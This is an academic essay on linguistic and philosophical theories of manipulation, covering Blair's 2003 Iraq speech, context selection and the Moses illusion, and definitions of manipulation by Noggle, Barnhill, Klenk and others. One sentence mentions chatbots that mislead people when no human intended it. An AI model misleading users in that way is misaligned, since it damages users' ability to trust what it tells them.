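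The motion before the House contained a less conspicuous device. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of parliamentary debates, it asked the House to declare that it "recognises that Iraq's weapons of mass destruction" and its missiles are a threat. In his 2010 paper, van Dijk explains that "recognise" is a *factive* verb, which people use for things they take to be facts. The phrase "Iraq's weapons of mass destruction" also takes for granted that the weapons existed, which later turned out to be false. Linguists call an assumption of this kind a *presupposition*. It usually remains in place when somebody denies the rest of the sentence, so an MP who replied "Iraq's weapons are no threat to us" would still have seemed to accept that Iraq had them.

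The precise details in the speech also helped Blair. He said that when United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, there was no account of what had happened to 10,000 litres of anthrax, up to 6,500 chemical munitions and at least 80 tonnes of mustard gas. Van Dijk argues that such precise descriptions make the evidence seem more plausible. However, the figures showed only how much material was unaccounted for, not whether it still existed.

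Van Dijk's judgments about individual words are less secure. In his 2006 paper he treats Blair's remark that Saddam Hussein had "brutalised" the Iraqi people as hyperbole that makes the enemy look bad. In 2010 he accepts that a negative description can become established historical knowledge, and says that a mild description of genocide would be intolerable. Saddam's government had killed thousands of its own citizens with chemical weapons, and it is hard to think of a milder word that would have been more accurate. An analyst who counts strong words as evidence of manipulation needs to check whether the facts justified them.

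It is also unclear how much the speech changed what MPs believed. Van Dijk infers its effects from its wording and the political situation, and does not report testing or interviewing the audience. He thinks MPs fully understood many of Blair's moves. But they lacked the secret intelligence, Labour members risked bringing down their own government if they voted against him, and opponents of the war could expect accusations of disloyalty to the troops or sympathy for Saddam. Van Dijk even suggests that MPs could be manipulated into supporting the motion while knowing that Blair was manipulating them. However, an MP who saw through the argument and voted for the war to protect his career gave in to pressure without forming the mental model Blair wanted, and van Dijk's theory of memory does little to explain this.

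### Context selection

Maillat and Oswald share van Dijk's interest in what goes on in the hearer's mind, but they mean something different by "context". In *Discourse, context and cognition*, van Dijk (2006) treats context as a participant's own mental model of the situation they are communicating in. Maillat and Oswald take their sense of the word from *relevance theory*, Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's account of how people understand one another. In that theory, a context is the set of background assumptions that a hearer combines with an utterance to interpret it.

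Suppose a landlord is showing a flat on a Sunday to a man who sleeps badly. The landlord asks sympathetically about the man's present flat, which is above a bar, and they talk for ten minutes about shouting at two in the morning. Then the landlord says, "This is a quiet street." The man is delighted. He walked past a building site with a crane on his way there, and he knows that builders start early on weekdays, but he does not think of it.

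In Maillat and Oswald, in *Constraining context*, the process would go as follows:

1. The words do not settle everything the speaker means. "Quiet" could mean quiet today, quiet at night or quiet all week, so the visitor has to add assumptions of his own.
2. He starts with assumptions that take little effort to bring to mind. After ten minutes of conversation about the bar, these are about drunks and lost sleep.
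3. He combines them with the landlord's remark and draws a conclusion that matters to him, that he will sleep well here. In relevance theory, an utterance is more relevant the more it changes or strengthens what a hearer believes, and less relevant the more effort it takes to understand.
4. Once the remark seems relevant enough, he stops adding assumptions. He never reaches the building site, which would have made him doubt the conclusion.

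In Maillat and Oswald's definition, a manipulator makes a limited context so prominent that the hearer interprets an utterance within it and does not go on to the wider context, where the utterance would conflict with something the hearer knows. The remark about the street is harmless enough by itself, and the manipulation lies mainly in the conversation that prepared the visitor to hear it.

A manipulator can make assumptions prominent by making them easier to bring to mind, as the landlord did, or by making the hearer more confident of them. Repetition can do both. Maillat and Oswald cite psychological research on the *validity effect*, in which people rate a statement as more valid after hearing it repeatedly, whether or not they believed it at first. Their example of added confidence is a group of military analysts who worked for major American television channels as independent experts.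 In 2008, journalists produced evidence that the Pentagon had been briefing these analysts on how to assess its operations. Viewers who thought the analysts were independent naturally trusted them more than they would have trusted a Pentagon spokesman.

The theory seems to fit another of their cases less well. On 11 September 2001, shortly after the attacks on the World Trade Center, Jo Moore, a British government adviser, emailed colleagues to suggest that it was a good day to get out bad news they wanted to bury. She had in mind an announcement about councillors' expenses. Maillat and Oswald argue that thoughts of the attacks would so overwhelm people that they would find an unrelated announcement hardly relevant and soon forget it. That is probably right, but a reader who overlooks an announcement has barely interpreted it at all, let alone misinterpreted it in a limited context. Van Dijk's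 remarks about attention explain this case more simply.

### The Moses illusion

The best-known experimental support for Maillat and Oswald's account is the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson published the original experiment in 1981. Maillat and Oswald write in their 2009 article that up to two thirds of the participants missed the mistake, but in *Constraining context* they write that more than two thirds did. Both figures refer to the same experiment, so "about two thirds" is a reasonable reading but not an exact rate.

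Maillat and Oswald adopt an explanation by Nicholas Allott and Paula Rubio Fernández, who argue that people process the name "Moses" only shallowly. People take it to mean some important man in the Bible, which fits a question about the Ark, and do not recall that he led the Israelites out of Egypt. Erickson and Mattson found that people noticed the mistake more often when the question named Richard Nixon. According to Maillat and Oswald, other biblical figures such as Abraham also made the mistake easier to notice, so a biblical name is not always enough to hide it. They point out that Moses and Noah are both old men with heavy responsibilities and a connection with water.

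Maillat and Oswald add that the task itself narrows the context. The participants are taking what looks like a general knowledge test, and once they have the number, they have done what the experimenter asked. In Maillat and Oswald's terms, the question is both the utterance *U* and the means of keeping the hearer within *C*.

People who miss the mistake about Moses know about Noah but fail to use that knowledge at the right moment. The visitor to the flat is in much the same position, since he has seen the crane. These cases differ from the usual one described by van Dijk, in which victims of manipulation lack knowledge. Giving such people more facts might therefore do less good than giving them time or a reason to think again.

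Stephen Barton and Anthony Sanford (1993) gave people a short story about an air crash on a border and asked where the authorities should bury the survivors. Maillat and Oswald cite this work as evidence that people can overlook a mistake like burying survivors even after being warned that the text contains anomalies, though they concede that a more precise warning might have worked better.

Not everyone who answers "two" has been fooled. Some participants report that they noticed the wrong name but, to complete the task, helpfully answered the question that was obviously meant. Answering "two" also does them no harm. The experiment shows that people can overlook something they know, but not how often they do so when they stand to lose money or distrust the person asking.

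### Iraq and the attacks of 11 September

Maillat and Oswald's main political example is the American government's case for war against Iraq. Here *U* is "We must wage war against Iraq", and *C* contains the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that the government made people interpret the proposal in the context of these attacks and kept them from considering a wider context, *C′*, in which Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks. Psychologists call vivid, emotional memories like those of the attacks *flashbulb memories*. They come to mind so readily that a hearer may find the proposal sufficiently relevant without considering anything else.

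As evidence of a deliberate strategy, Maillat and Oswald describe the case of Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whom the CIA sent to investigate a report that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. Wilson dismissed the report as dubious. In January 2003, President George W. Bush nevertheless told Congress that, according to the British government, Saddam Hussein had recently sought uranium from Africa. By the time the invasion began, roughly half of Americans thought Saddam was connected with the September 11 attacks, according to a nationwide survey that Maillat and Oswald cite without naming. They conclude that the strategy had been extremely successful.

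The evidence does not quite support this conclusion. Someone could believe that Iraq wanted uranium without believing that it had helped to attack New York, so Wilson's findings do not directly concern the belief the survey measured. A single survey also cannot show whether the government's statements caused that belief. That would require knowing how many people held it beforehand, or comparing people who heard the statements with similar people who did not.

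The Iraq example also differs from the Moses illusion. Nearly everyone who misses the wrong name knows about Noah, but many Americans in 2003 knew nothing about Iraq that they could have used to question its supposed connection with the attacks. The government therefore had no such knowledge to keep out of their minds. Van Dijk's emphasis on missing knowledge explains their position better than Maillat and Oswald's emphasis on unused knowledge. Maillat and Oswald's theory would fit much better for a citizen who had read that there was no evidence of a connection but did not think of it while listening to a speech about the attacks.

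Maillat and Oswald rightly say that researchers can test the theory by experiment. For the test to be fair, researchers would have to measure how prominent the assumptions were before finding out whether the hearers had been misled. Otherwise an analyst could explain any result afterwards by saying that *C* had or had not been prominent enough. For instance, researchers could give two groups the same facts about a building site, let only one of them talk about noisy bars, and then ask both whether they would take the flat.

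### Four ways to mislead, and what presuppositions can do

The communication researcher Steven McCornack classified misleading messages in *Information Manipulation Theory* (1992). He started from Grice's four groups of maxims and argued that speakers deceive by departing from them covertly, while hearers go on assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Imagine that a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident. The seller knows that it once hit a wall at speed, and that somebody also scraped a door in a car park. He could mislead her in four ways:

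- *Quality*: "No, never." This is a lie.
- *Quantity*: "Somebody scraped the door in a car park." This is true, but leaves out the wall.
- *Relation*: "It passed its inspection last week." This changes the subject, although the buyer may take it as an answer.
- *Manner*: "It's had the sort of wear and tear you'd expect." This is too vague for the buyer to tell what happened.

Only the first answer is false, but each may leave the buyer with much the same false belief. The list is useful because it includes omissions and evasions, which an analyst looking only for lies would miss. It also fits the theories of van Dijk and of Maillat and Oswald fairly well. Hearing about the scraped door gives the buyer a mental model of a minor accident, and she may find the answer so satisfactory that she does not ask about other accidents. However, like ICAR's notion of the "passive lie", the list leaves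 open which omissions matter.

Presuppositions can also mislead, since they let a speaker introduce a claim without appearing to make it. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus tested their effect on memory in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975). In one experiment, 150 students watched a short film of a car accident and then answered questions about it. Half had to say how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn" on a country road, although the film showed no barn. The other half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3 per cent of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7 per cent of the second.

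The mere mention of a barn, whether presupposed or not, might explain that difference. Another experiment in the same paper partly addresses this problem. Some participants answered questions that presupposed things missing from the film, such as whether they had seen the children getting on the school bus. Others answered direct questions, such as whether they had seen a school bus, and a control group answered neither. A week later, about 29 per cent of the answers from the first group reported the missing things, against 16 per cent after direct questions and 8 per cent in the control group. Presupposing something therefore had a larger effect than asking about it. However, Loftus did not compare presuppositions with plain assertions, so her results do not show that "Iraq's weapons of mass destruction" is more persuasive than "Iraq has weapons of mass destruction". Most participants resisted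 the suggestion, even though they had no reason to distrust the questions.

Research on the Moses illusion supports the idea that people scrutinise some parts of a sentence more than others. Serge Brédart and Karin Modolo (1988) found that people noticed more often that Moses had been named instead of Noah when the sentence emphasised the name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark". Readers seem less likely to notice a false detail in a part of the sentence that isn't emphasised.

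A presupposed claim can still be challenged, as Blair found in the Commons. He remarked that the war had divided "the main parties" internally, which presupposed that the united Liberal Democrats were not a main party. Members immediately interrupted, repeating the phrase as a question, and Blair had to correct himself, which he did with a joke about opportunism and error. The Liberal Democrats had an obvious reason to notice the presupposition because it was about them.

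### Epistemic vigilance

If hearers accepted everything that fitted the context, liars would succeed so often that listening would do more harm than good. Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people therefore have mental mechanisms for checking what others tell them. Hearers check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content is consistent with what they already believe.

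Children begin to make such checks early. In experiments by Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris (2005), preschool children watched one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. When the two people then gave different names for an unfamiliar object, four-year-olds tended to believe the one who had been right before. Adults are cautious too. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger (2000) found that people usually give more weight to their own estimate than to someone else's, and that they learn to discount a poor adviser further.

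Van Dijk's examples also include many people who resisted manipulation. By his account, most British citizens opposed the invasion of Iraq despite Blair's arguments, and Spanish voters turned against Aznar within days of the Madrid bombings. He accepts that some people are too sceptical or well informed to be manipulated, and that manipulation works less well once critical voices reach a large audience, as they did during the Vietnam War. His theory of mental models can explain this resistance, because people interpret news using what they already believe. A pacifist and a militarist who read the same report about Iraq will form different models of the war.

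Maillat and Oswald rely on Sperber's relevance theory, and on his remark with two colleagues in 1995 that people are "nearly-incorrigible 'cognitive optimists'" who trust their spontaneous thinking without rechecking it. His work can support the other side too, because people can trust their own thoughts and still be wary of other people's claims. This may be why it is often effective to let hearers draw the conclusion themselves. If the landlord had said, "You will sleep well here every night of the week," his visitor might have wondered how he could know. Instead he said only that the street was quiet and let the visitor reach the conclusion, which may then have felt more like an observation than a salesman's promise.

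Vigilance also depends on the evidence available to readers. In the first hours after the Madrid bombings, a careful voter could have found the government's story credible, because it fit what he had heard about ETA's earlier attacks and ministers are normally good sources on a police investigation. Caution could not help voters much until there was new evidence and other people were willing to publish it.

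### Honest uses of the same methods

None of these mechanisms is unique to manipulation. The headline "Court clears candidate" draws attention to one fact and helps readers organise the rest, just as the headline about parking fines does. When a history teacher describes one family's experience of a famine and then asks what famines have in common, she moves her pupils from a model of an event to a general attitude. Van Dijk says that manipulation involves no special mental processes. In his view, cognitive analysis can explain how people are manipulated through control of their minds, but not why this is wrong. He explains that by returning to the interests of dominant groups and people's right to proper information.

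Maillat and Oswald also think that hearers interpret manipulative and ordinary utterances by the same process. They try to separate the two by saying that a manipulator restricts the context that hearers consider. But a person who shouts "Fire!" in a hotel corridor also does this, since the guests then think about smoke and stairs and little else. Nobody would call the warning manipulative if there were a fire.

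An analyst could reply that manipulation misleads people and the warning does not, but applying that distinction requires knowing which assumptions the hearer should have considered. A theory of how hearers select assumptions cannot supply this. If the builders near the flat are staying for two years, the landlord's visitor should have thought about the crane. If they are taking the crane down on Monday and the street will then be quiet, the same ten minutes of conversation about the bar only saved him a needless worry.

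## Must manipulation be hidden or intended?

The landlord who talked about the noisy bar would have lost a tenant if he had explained what he was doing, whereas a guest who shouts "Fire!" in a hotel corridor could explain himself fully and give the other guests even more reason to run. This suggests looking at the speaker as well as the hearer, and asking whether the speaker hides something or means to mislead.

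Everyday speech gives some support to the idea that manipulation must be hidden. Maillat and Oswald point out that people say "Let me persuade you to come to the cinema with me", but that "Let me manipulate you to come to the cinema with me" sounds wrong unless it is a joke. They credit Herman Parret with making a broader version of the point in 1978. Speech act theorists, who study promising, warning and other things that people do by speaking, hold that speakers can always say what they mean. Nobody can manipulate a person by announcing it, so Parret concluded that either the idea of a speech act of manipulating is self-defeating or the theory is wrong.

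The oddness of saying "let me manipulate you" is weaker evidence than it seems that manipulation must be hidden. The phrase may sound odd only because "manipulate" is a word of blame, and people seldom use such words for what they are in the middle of doing, even when they do it openly. Insults are usually open, yet nobody insults a neighbour by saying "I insult you". Nagging isn't secret either, but "let me nag you into coming" is an odd invitation.

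### What can a manipulator hide?

Anyone who thinks that manipulation is covert needs to say what the manipulator covers up. There are at least four possibilities:

- *The aim.* ICAR's encyclopedia salesman uses a friendly chat as a decoy, and his customers do not realise that it will end in a purchase.
- *The speaker's identity.* In black propaganda, which ICAR also describes, a hostile source poses as a harmless one.
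- *The technique.* Maillat and Oswald mention speakers who use "us" and "them" to divide people without their noticing, and group pressure that somebody has arranged.
- *The relevant facts.* The newspaper that supported the candidate's opponent hid her acquittal.

A speaker can hide one of these and be open about the others. Everybody knows, for example, that a car salesman wants to sell a car, but he may still hide something else on the list. Maillat and Oswald find the variety discouraging, because if a theory requires manipulation to be covert, analysts may have to look for a different kind of covertness in each case.

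The list does help explain why Barton and Sanford's readers overlooked the buried survivors despite a warning. Maillat and Oswald suggest that covertness may therefore be unnecessary, since the warning had removed it and the trick still worked. A few lines later, they write that they want to keep covertness as a requirement for manipulation, but that such a varied notion is hard to build into a model. The warning didn't tell readers which word was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that a trick can work when nothing is hidden. It does give reason to doubt that a general warning will protect people.

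### Manipulation as hidden influence

In an influential paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that manipulation is hidden influence on someone's decisions. On their account, the manipulator acts on purpose and exploits a weakness in how the other person decides, such as a bias most people share or a fear of her own. She is not aware of the influence and could not easily discover it by asking herself what was affecting her choice.

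Persuasion and coercion are both more open than manipulation. A robber, for example, wants his victim to notice the gun. Susser and colleagues count deception as one kind of manipulation, such as when a man pretends that a mother is coming to visit so that his partner will clean the house. He could also hide his influence without lying, by how he frames the facts or by quietly playing on guilt. Susser and colleagues think a nutrition label is not manipulative, because it helps people reflect. A cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating the customers, though perhaps for a good enough reason.

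Their account explains why concealment matters. People are influenced all day and mostly do not mind, because they can notice the influence and allow for it. The nurse could have discounted her financial adviser's enthusiasm if she had known about his commission. Hidden influence takes away part of the freedom that legitimate persuasion leaves people.

But some people seem to manipulate openly. In a workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Anne Barnhill imagines a woman called Janice who has booked a trip to Brazil. Over a weekend her father, Mike, keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Barnhill thinks Janice may know exactly what he is doing and how. This version is not the best test of whether manipulation can be open, though, because Mike's talk of fear conceals what really bothers him, which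 is that Janice ought to be saving her money. In a chapter published in 2014, Barnhill changed the story so that the trip is to New York and Mike sincerely thinks the city is too dangerous.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly use guilt to pressure others have usually tried to hide it and failed. On their view, such people have, strictly speaking, only attempted to manipulate. This is an odd thing to say about Mike, because he got what he wanted. The reply is even less plausible for an example in Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), in which a teenager nags her parents for a new phone. She doesn't hide that she wants the phone, and her nagging couldn't work if she did.

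In a crueler case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness. He never hides that he wants her to relapse, and she knows how he is trying to make it happen. After a bad day she gives in, her work suffers and he gets the job.

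Michael Klenk (2021), in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses both Gorin's case and Barnhill's against the hidden-influence account, and adds one about advertising. An online marketing expert who is nearly thirty notices that advertisers are showing her more and more baby products. She knows why and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her plans not to have children. Klenk considers this manipulation too. It is a less convincing counterexample than the rival with the drinks, because part of the influence may still be hidden from her. She knows how the advertisers chose her, but may not notice how seeing the ads repeatedly affects her mood.

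Klenk also objects on grounds that do not depend on how people react to examples. Suppose a car salesman says, "Imagine what your colleagues will think", hoping that pride will make a customer choose a more expensive model. If manipulation requires successful concealment, he has manipulated her only if she fails to see through him, even though he does the same thing either way and she might see through him by pure luck. Klenk thinks this puts the responsibility in the wrong place, because it suggests that victims have a duty to be alert and encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining the manipulators.

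This objection proves less than Klenk supposes. Whether a poisoner kills anyone also depends on whether the victim drinks the tea, but nobody concludes that people have a duty to check their tea for poison. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesman tried to manipulate the customer and failed, and that he was wrong to try. Klenk considers this reply and says that Susser and colleagues reject it. They do keep the word "manipulate" for successful cases, but they also write that attempted covertness is central to manipulation, which is close to what Klenk says they deny. They cannot use this reply to explain the case of the rival with the drinks, who did not try to hide anything.

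Those who think manipulation must be hidden could say that open cases, such as nagging and guilt trips, are instead a mild form of pressure closer to coercion. Klenk admits that this would solve a real problem. If Janice sees what her father is doing and goes along with it willingly, it is hard to say what he has done wrong, and if she goes along unwillingly, it is hard to say why he has not coerced her. Requiring concealment would separate manipulation from both persuasion and coercion. But then the daughter who wrote to her father about her sleepless night would not be manipulating him, since he could see what she was doing.

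### True statements and Santa Claus

Manipulation does not seem to require saying anything false, although ICAR holds that it does. The landlord's street really was quiet that Sunday, and a school that wants parents to overlook its exam results can talk accurately and at length about its new swimming pool.

Parret's analysis shows that a speaker can mislead people without lying. He can get them to give up a sound belief or hold a doubtful one more firmly, and he can also prevent them from forming a sound belief. The school's visitors may go home believing nothing false about it, but without ever having wondered about the exams.

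A false statement isn't always manipulative either. A stranger whose watch has stopped may tell a traveller that she has plenty of time to catch the last train, but he is only mistaken. Even some deliberate falsehoods may not be manipulative. De Saussure and Schulz thought it would be counter-intuitive to say that parents manipulate a child by telling her about Santa Claus.

Maillat and Oswald are less sure. They compare Santa with unicorns. Children know that unicorns belong in fairy tales, but they believe in Santa, and some behave well all year in the hope of presents. Both stories are equally false, so falsehood cannot explain this difference. Maillat and Oswald think one could still call the Santa story manipulative as long as the child does not know it is false, and they leave the ethical question to others.

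It probably matters what the parents use the story for. A father who describes the reindeer because his daughter enjoys hearing about them is not trying to get her to do anything. If he tells her at eight o'clock on Christmas Eve that Santa only visits children who are asleep, he wants her to go to bed, and he has given her a reason he knows is untrue. Many people would forgive him, but they could hardly deny that what he did resembles manipulation.

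### The sincere disciple

The father knows that there is no Santa. Someone who believed in Santa could tell a child the same thing without meaning to trick her, and it would be strange to accuse him of manipulation. Likewise, in ICAR's example, a recruiter who tells a man that a job is not dangerous manipulates him only if she knows that it is dangerous.

Maillat and Oswald give a further reason for assuming that manipulation involves some deliberate intention to deceive. If manipulation is covert, the speaker has to hide something, and she cannot hide what she is not aware of.

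Van Dijk draws a similar line when he calls an obscure legal text manipulative if its writers meant to obstruct the reader. Two such texts may confuse readers equally, even if only one was meant to. Criminal law similarly separates murder from manslaughter by the killer's state of mind. But manslaughter is still a crime, and a speaker who did not intend to mislead anyone may still be to blame for how she tried to persuade them.

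The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks such a speaker can be a manipulator. He only has to aim to get somebody to do what he wants and be reckless about how he does it, and he need not be aware of this aim. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives when she thinks they are neglecting her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and in Manne's telling that seems to be their point, although Joan never consciously intends it. One can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but Noggle notes that young children pose a similar problem for theories that require complicated intentions, because children seem to behave manipulatively before they can form them.

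Maillat and Oswald first assume that manipulators intend to deceive, but then describe a case in which the speaker does not. The leaders of a revisionist group invent a misleading creed, and a disciple who sincerely believes it repeats it to others, who are misled as he was. Maillat and Oswald call this second-hand manipulation and offer two possible explanations. The leaders' intention may reach the listeners through the disciple without his knowing it. Or manipulation may not require intention at all, and the disciple manipulates people unknowingly because he narrows the context in which they interpret what he says. Maillat and Oswald prefer the second explanation, which defines manipulation by what happens to the hearer.

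That definition is awkward because sincere people often draw attention to some things and away from others, and some of them are mistaken. A neighbour who loves the street and has forgotten about the building site might tell the landlord's visitor how quiet it is and talk about the bar with just as much feeling. If the disciple is a manipulator, so is she, and calling someone a manipulator no longer implies much blame.

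It seems more accurate to say that the leaders manipulated the listeners through the disciple, who unknowingly passed on their deception. This explanation requires a dishonest leader at the start. But a creed might also develop among believers who each exaggerate a little and believe every word, in which case nobody would have intended to manipulate the listeners through him. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, raises a similar question about chatbots that mislead people when no identifiable human intended it.

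A manipulator need not intend to make anyone believe something. When Jo Moore suggested using 11 September to bury bad news, she wanted to keep the public from thinking about councillors' expenses, not to give them any particular belief about the subject. Maillat and Oswald think that distraction is another difficulty for theories based on intention, but this case hardly counts against requiring an intention, since Moore plainly had one.

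### Faulty states of mind

In a 1996 paper that Barnhill quotes at length, Robert Noggle tried to define manipulation without requiring it to be hidden. He compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological "levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion, each of which has ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation and make the situation's most important features stand out. In Noggle's definition, a person acts manipulatively when he tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what he himself considers ideal.

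This explains why the warning on a cigarette packet isn't manipulative. It frightens smokers, but the officials who put it there think smokers ought to be frightened, so they are trying to move the lever to the right place. Noggle calls this kind of influence "non-rational counseling". The landlord with the noisy bar was moving a lever to the wrong place, because he knew his visitor should be thinking about the builders.

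Whether a speaker is manipulating someone can depend on whose ideals count. Noggle uses the speaker's, so on his account a fanatic who thinks that everyone should be terrified of immigrants is not manipulating the people he terrifies. Jason Hanna and others prefer an objective standard, by which the fanatic does manipulate them if their terror is unwarranted. By that standard, however, a speaker who honestly misjudges a danger may be a manipulator too. Barnhill suspects that people do not use the word "manipulation" consistently enough to settle whose ideals count.

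Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her invented cases, a political adviser tells a president that approving some harsh policies will help him win re-election, and the president approves them for that reason. He falls short of an ideal, since he should have thought about whether the policies were right, but the adviser only appealed to his self-interest, which Barnhill does not call manipulation. She does call it manipulation when, in another version, a colleague flatters the president about being the kind of man who makes tough decisions and he agrees because he is insecure.

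Barnhill therefore adds the condition that the person falls short of the ideals in ways that are typically not in the person's self-interest, or are likely not to be in the situation at hand. The word "typically" allows for manipulation that benefits the victim. A patient benefits when a nurse flirts with him to get him to take his heart medicine, but people who give in to flirting usually do not. The condition also seems to explain why Barnhill thinks that a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing is manipulating the buyers, while a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window is not manipulating anyone. People who let a smell influence them in buying a house may regret it for years. Another explanation, which does not involve people's interests, is that passers-by learn something about what is for sale from the smell of the bakery.

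Neither Noggle's 1996 account nor Barnhill's deals easily with nagging, because the parents who finally buy the phone need not have a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In a 2025 book, Noggle proposes that all manipulators induce mistakes, and that the mistake in cases of pressure is *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgment. The parents still think the phone is a bad idea, but they buy it anyway. Shlomo Cohen, in another 2025 book, doubts this claim about pressure. One reason for doubt is that the parents may have sensibly decided that a peaceful house is worth buying the phone for. They would then have made no mistake, and it would follow from Noggle's proposal that their daughter has not manipulated them, however long she nagged.

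Cohen thinks that no definition will work. He sees manipulation as operating a person like a machine, and says that instances resemble the clearest cases to varying degrees. Exploiting a weakness and not being transparent both increase the resemblance, but neither is essential. He counts much of the tact that people use to spare one another embarrassment as manipulation, so he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. Barnhill, who expected readers to raise counterexamples, had already been tempted by Felicia Ackerman's earlier version of this idea.

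### Indifference to reasons

Gorin and Klenk both start from the idea that a fair persuader's influence should be connected to reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. The victim may still reason well. If an adviser tells a nurse only about a fund's growth and she moves her pension into it, she has reasoned well from what she knew, but the adviser would have recommended the fund whether or not it suited her.

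In his entry, Noggle asks which reasons Gorin has in mind, since people have both moral and prudential reasons and don't recognise all of them. Janice may have a moral reason to spare her parents' feelings but no reason of her own to stay at home. Mike's influence tracks one kind of reason and ignores the other. In 2025, Massimo Renzo took the related view that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons to make them respond badly. He counts doing the right thing for the wrong reason as responding badly, which seems to fit the sick man whose friend got him to the hospital without mentioning the needle.

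Klenk's definition requires less planning. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and he chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person the reasons for it, if there are any. A car salesman who sincerely believes that the car is right for the customer still manipulates her if he appeals to her pride merely because that works. Klenk first called this careless influence, but found that "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are cunning and plan everything. In a later blog post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls it indifference instead. The companion post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* also changes the intention condition, requiring only that the influence is not accidental.

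To find out whether someone was indifferent, Klenk suggests asking what he would have done otherwise. If the designers of a meditation app would have sent the same reminders even if these gave users no reason to meditate, the reminders are manipulative. (Klenk's manuscript has the two answers the wrong way round, apparently by a slip.)

The table applies five accounts to three people. The first is Mike, the father in the New York story, who hides nothing and thinks Janice ought to feel extremely guilty. The second is the father who uses Santa to get his daughter to bed, and the third is the disciple with the false creed. Barnhill and Klenk both say Mike is manipulative. The other answers in the table are what the definitions seem to imply.

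| Account | Mike | Santa at bedtime | The disciple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | No, because he hides nothing | Yes | No, because he hides nothing |
| Noggle (1996): a state of mind that the speaker considers faulty | No, because he thinks the guilt is right | Yes | No, because he thinks the creed is true |
| Barnhill (2014): falling short of ideals, usually against one's interests | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Unclear, since the false belief does little harm | Yes, if the speaker's own ideals do not decide |
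| Gorin (2018): deliberate failure to track reasons | Yes, if he would say it whether or not she had reason to stay | Yes | No, if he is trying to give good reasons |
| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Yes | Yes, but perhaps permissibly | Only if he would use whatever wins converts |

The accounts differ most over Mike, who tells Janice that her parents will be sick with fear. Barnhill's draft definition would have cleared him of manipulation because it judged the victim's state of mind by the manipulator's ideals, but the definition she published in 2014 omits the reference to those ideals. Klenk's verdict assumes that Mike is indifferent to whether he reveals a reason to Janice, which the story does not establish. If what he says about her parents is true, he has revealed a reason for staying at home, and he is indifferent only if he would have said it even without thinking it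 a reason.

The disciple's case also shows why it helps to separate what the speaker does from what happens to the hearer. Klenk defines manipulative action, and he says that a full theory would also need an account of manipulated behaviour. His later chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* gives one, tracing manipulated behaviour to an injustice. If we combine the two accounts, the disciple's listeners could be victims of manipulation even though he is not a manipulator.

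One obvious objection to Klenk's definition is that it applies to too many people. Most shopkeepers do not care whether they reveal a customer's reasons for buying a coat, as long as she buys it. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation is not bad by definition. Parents often influence small children in this way, and often properly. He adds in his 2025 chapter that people who want only to make others healthier may still use manipulative means. His reply is consistent, but it means that showing the shopkeeper is manipulative does not settle whether he did anything wrong. Klenk leaves that question to a separate theory of which influences are appropriate.

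His definition may also miss some manipulators, because it mentions only the reasons *for* doing what the speaker wants. A campaigner might sincerely want her neighbours to understand the case against a new bypass. She shows them sound figures on noise and cost, chosen because they are good reasons to oppose it, but never mentions the children hit by lorries on the existing road. She is not indifferent to revealing reasons, yet she has withheld something her neighbours needed to weigh. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, she is a manipulator if she knows that the accidents matter, but not if she has convinced herself that they don't, even though her neighbours are equally uninformed in both cases.

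## When does argument turn into manipulation?

Theorists of argument care less about a speaker's state of mind than about whether other people can challenge her and get a proper reply. Suppose the campaigner against the bypass had held a meeting, and somebody had asked about the children hit by lorries. She would have had to answer, and her neighbours could then have weighed the accidents against the noise and the cost.

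### Seeking agreement and seeking success

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas contrasts two ways of getting people to do things. In *communicative action*, people coordinate their plans by reaching agreement on claims that any of them may challenge. Suppose a manager says to a shop assistant, "Please work on Saturday, because we have to finish the stocktaking by Monday and it's your turn." She is claiming that what she says is true, that she is entitled to ask, and that she is sincere. The assistant can reply that the stocktaking isn't due for another week, that he worked last Saturday, or that she wants him there so that her nephew can have the day off.

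In *strategic action*, a person tries to get the decision she wants by whatever means will work. The manager could do this openly, by offering double pay or threatening to cut the assistant's hours. She could also do it covertly, by pretending to seek agreement. If she asks everyone what would be fair when she has already filled in the rota, the staff may accept the rota because they think they had a say. Habermas calls this conscious deception manipulation. He also describes an unconscious kind, *systematically distorted communication*, in which people deceive themselves about what they are doing. A manager might sincerely believe that she consults her staff, although nothing they say ever changes the rota.

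Concealed strategic action depends on the honest communication it imitates. For example, a sham consultation would not deceive staff who expected every consultation to be a sham.

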